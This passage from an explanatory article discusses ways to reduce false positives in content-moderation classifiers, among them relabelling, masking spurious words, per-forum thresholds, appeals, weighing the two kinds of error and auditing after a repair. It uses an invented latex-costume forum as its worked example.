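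Correcting labels worked better for African American English. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from that dialect in white-aligned English, then relabelled the original tweet as harmless if a classifier judged the new version harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes they checked. False positives on the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, compared with 13.7% for the best of the other methods, training on the hardest third of the data. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the machine rewriting in practice, but their general point also applies to the invented platform, whose engineers would do better to correct the 300 wrong labels from the latex forum than to train around them.

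Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, asked whether all misleading words need the same treatment. They ranked words by how strongly they were associated with hate speech on Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Two annotators separated words that can express hatred, such as slurs, from spurious ones, and divided the spurious ones into identity words ("muslim", "women") and others ("people", "country"). During training, the researchers replaced the spurious words with a meaningless placeholder.

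Hiding identity words reduced false positives, in some cases to less than a third of the original rate. For a classifier trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, the share of harmless posts with identity words that were wrongly flagged fell from 40.2% to 11.6%, but the F1 score also fell, from 67.7 to 63.1. Hiding the other spurious words lowered false positives only to 36.9% in the same test and raised them in some others.

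This result may not hold for community vocabulary, even though words like "latex" belong with the second kind. Ramponi and Tonelli measured false positives only on posts with identity words. They didn't check whether hiding "country", for instance, helped harmless posts about countries. Their list also favoured words linked with hate on several platforms, which would leave out the vocabulary of most small scenes.

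### Thresholds, context, review and appeals

A platform that buys its classifier from another company often can't retrain it, but it can change how it uses the scores. Raising the threshold for one forum is quick and doesn't affect other forums. However, like the keyword correction tested on WildGuard, it doesn't change what the model has learned, and it lets through some harmful posts along with the harmless ones.

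*HaloGuard 1.0* describes setting a separate threshold for each harm category and responding differently to different scores. An application might automatically block a prompt that scores high for requesting help with a cyberattack, but send a less certain case about professional advice to a larger model or a person. The report doesn't test how much these steps reduce either kind of error.

There is modest evidence that adding context helps. Giving a classifier the subreddit a comment came from made it somewhat less likely to label reclaimed slurs as derogatory. But a forum's name can also mislead a classifier. If the classifier already links latex with pornography, it might give a higher score to every post in a forum with "latex" in its name, including posts about parking at an event.

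Human review helps only if the reviewers understand the community. On the invented platform, reviewers would have to read 240 flagged costume posts to clear the 200 harmless ones, and an outsider might uphold many of the mistaken flags. Reviewers also need to see the surrounding conversation, because without it even trained annotators misread many comments from a parody forum.

Appeals leave the work of correcting errors to the people whose posts were misclassified. Bluesky's "sexual-figurative" label, often applied as a correction after an appeal, typically took more than a week to arrive. By then, most people who might have seen the artwork had moved on. Appeals also don't help people who give up or never learn that a filter hid their post. The lasting value of appeals may be as training data, because each successful one supplies a harmless example that a person has checked.

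### When the word really is evidence

Some community words do help predict harm, and a repair that ignores this lets harmful posts through. On the invented platform, 5% of posts with "latex" are harmful, compared with 1% of all posts. A moderator who knew only that one of two posts contained "latex" would be right to check that one first. Slurs, drug slang and coded terms for illegal material can be much stronger evidence.

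Suppose the naive Bayes model scores a short advertisement for explicit latex videos as well as the question about the dress. The advertisement's words other than "latex" put its probability of harm at 30%, and the platform blocks anything above 50%.

| Harmless "latex" posts added to the scraped training set | Weight of "latex" (log-odds) | Dress question | Advertisement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.0 | 73%, blocked | 90%, blocked |
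| 57 | 1.65 | 41%, allowed | 69%, blocked |
| 380 | about 0 | 12%, allowed | 30%, allowed |

With 57 extra posts, the word has the same likelihood ratio in the training set as on the platform, and the classifier allows the dress question and blocks the advertisement. With 380, the word has no weight, and the classifier lets the advertisement through. The objection is therefore a good argument against making every suspect word neutral, but not against correcting the original weight, which was wrong.

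Language models, by contrast, can learn that "latex" matters next to a video link but not next to "talc", so training them on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples containing the word needn't make them ignore it. The operator has to test whether a particular model has learned this, using harmful posts that contain the word.

### Weighing the two errors

An operator has to decide how many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed harmful post. Call this number *k*. If the score is a true probability *p*, removing a post does less damage than leaving it up when

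*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

The right threshold is 0.5 if *k* is 1 and 0.2 if *k* is 4. The rule fails for the latex costume posts because their scores are too high. Every flagged post in this group scored above 0.5, but only 17% of the flags are correct. A higher threshold for these posts partly compensates.

Suppose all 800 harmless and 40 harmful costume posts are in one forum, and the operator tests two repairs. The last two columns count changes on the rest of the platform.

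| Invented option | Wrong flags, costume forum | Missed harm, costume forum | Extra wrong flags elsewhere | Extra missed harm elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No repair | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher threshold in the forum | 40 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining with contrastive examples | 60 | 2 | 20 | 1 |

The total damage is 200 with no repair, 40 + 8*k* with the higher threshold and 80 + 3*k* with retraining. The higher threshold is best if *k* is below 8, retraining is best between 8 and 40, and making no repair is best above 40. A platform might choose a *k* of 5 for a suggestive advertisement and several hundred for a credible threat, so the best choice can differ between categories in the same forum.

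A simple total does not show who is harmed. All 200 wrong flags fall on one small group, whose members may stop posting, while the harm from a missed advertisement is spread over everyone who sees it. An operator can give extra weight to repeated errors against the same people, but has to decide how much without a formula.

### Measuring again after the repair

The audit after a repair has to measure both error rates again, in the community the repair targeted and everywhere else. Retraining shifts the scores, so the old threshold may be stricter or more lenient than before. The fairest way to compare the two versions is to set each one's threshold so that it catches the same share of harmful posts, then count the wrong flags.

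The test posts must be new, because a classifier trained on templates or twins may recognise their style without having learned anything about intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the useful precaution of keeping a harmful prompt, its twin and all their translations together in either the training data or the test data. When testing on a community's language, it is even better to use posts that members have written since the repair.

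Auditors should then repeat the word swaps, including words that often accompany the repaired one. If "latex" no longer raises the score but "catsuit" now does, the repair has only moved the shortcut to another word. Auditors also need to test many harmful posts that contain the repaired word, because a classifier that caught all 40 harmful costume posts in a test could still miss about 7% of such posts in the long run.

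One training run isn't enough to judge a repair either. Ravuru and Srivastava tried a variant of last-layer retraining on sentence pairs three times, changing only the random starting conditions, and BERT's accuracy was 52%, 72% and 80%. An operator who saw only the third run would have released a repair that could easily have failed.

Finally, someone should reread the remaining misses and false positives to check whether the labels are wrong. Astroware did this for 1,420 errors and decided, by its own rules, that the benchmark's label was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false positives. Correcting those labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%, while its false positive rate fell only from 4.3% to 3.2%.
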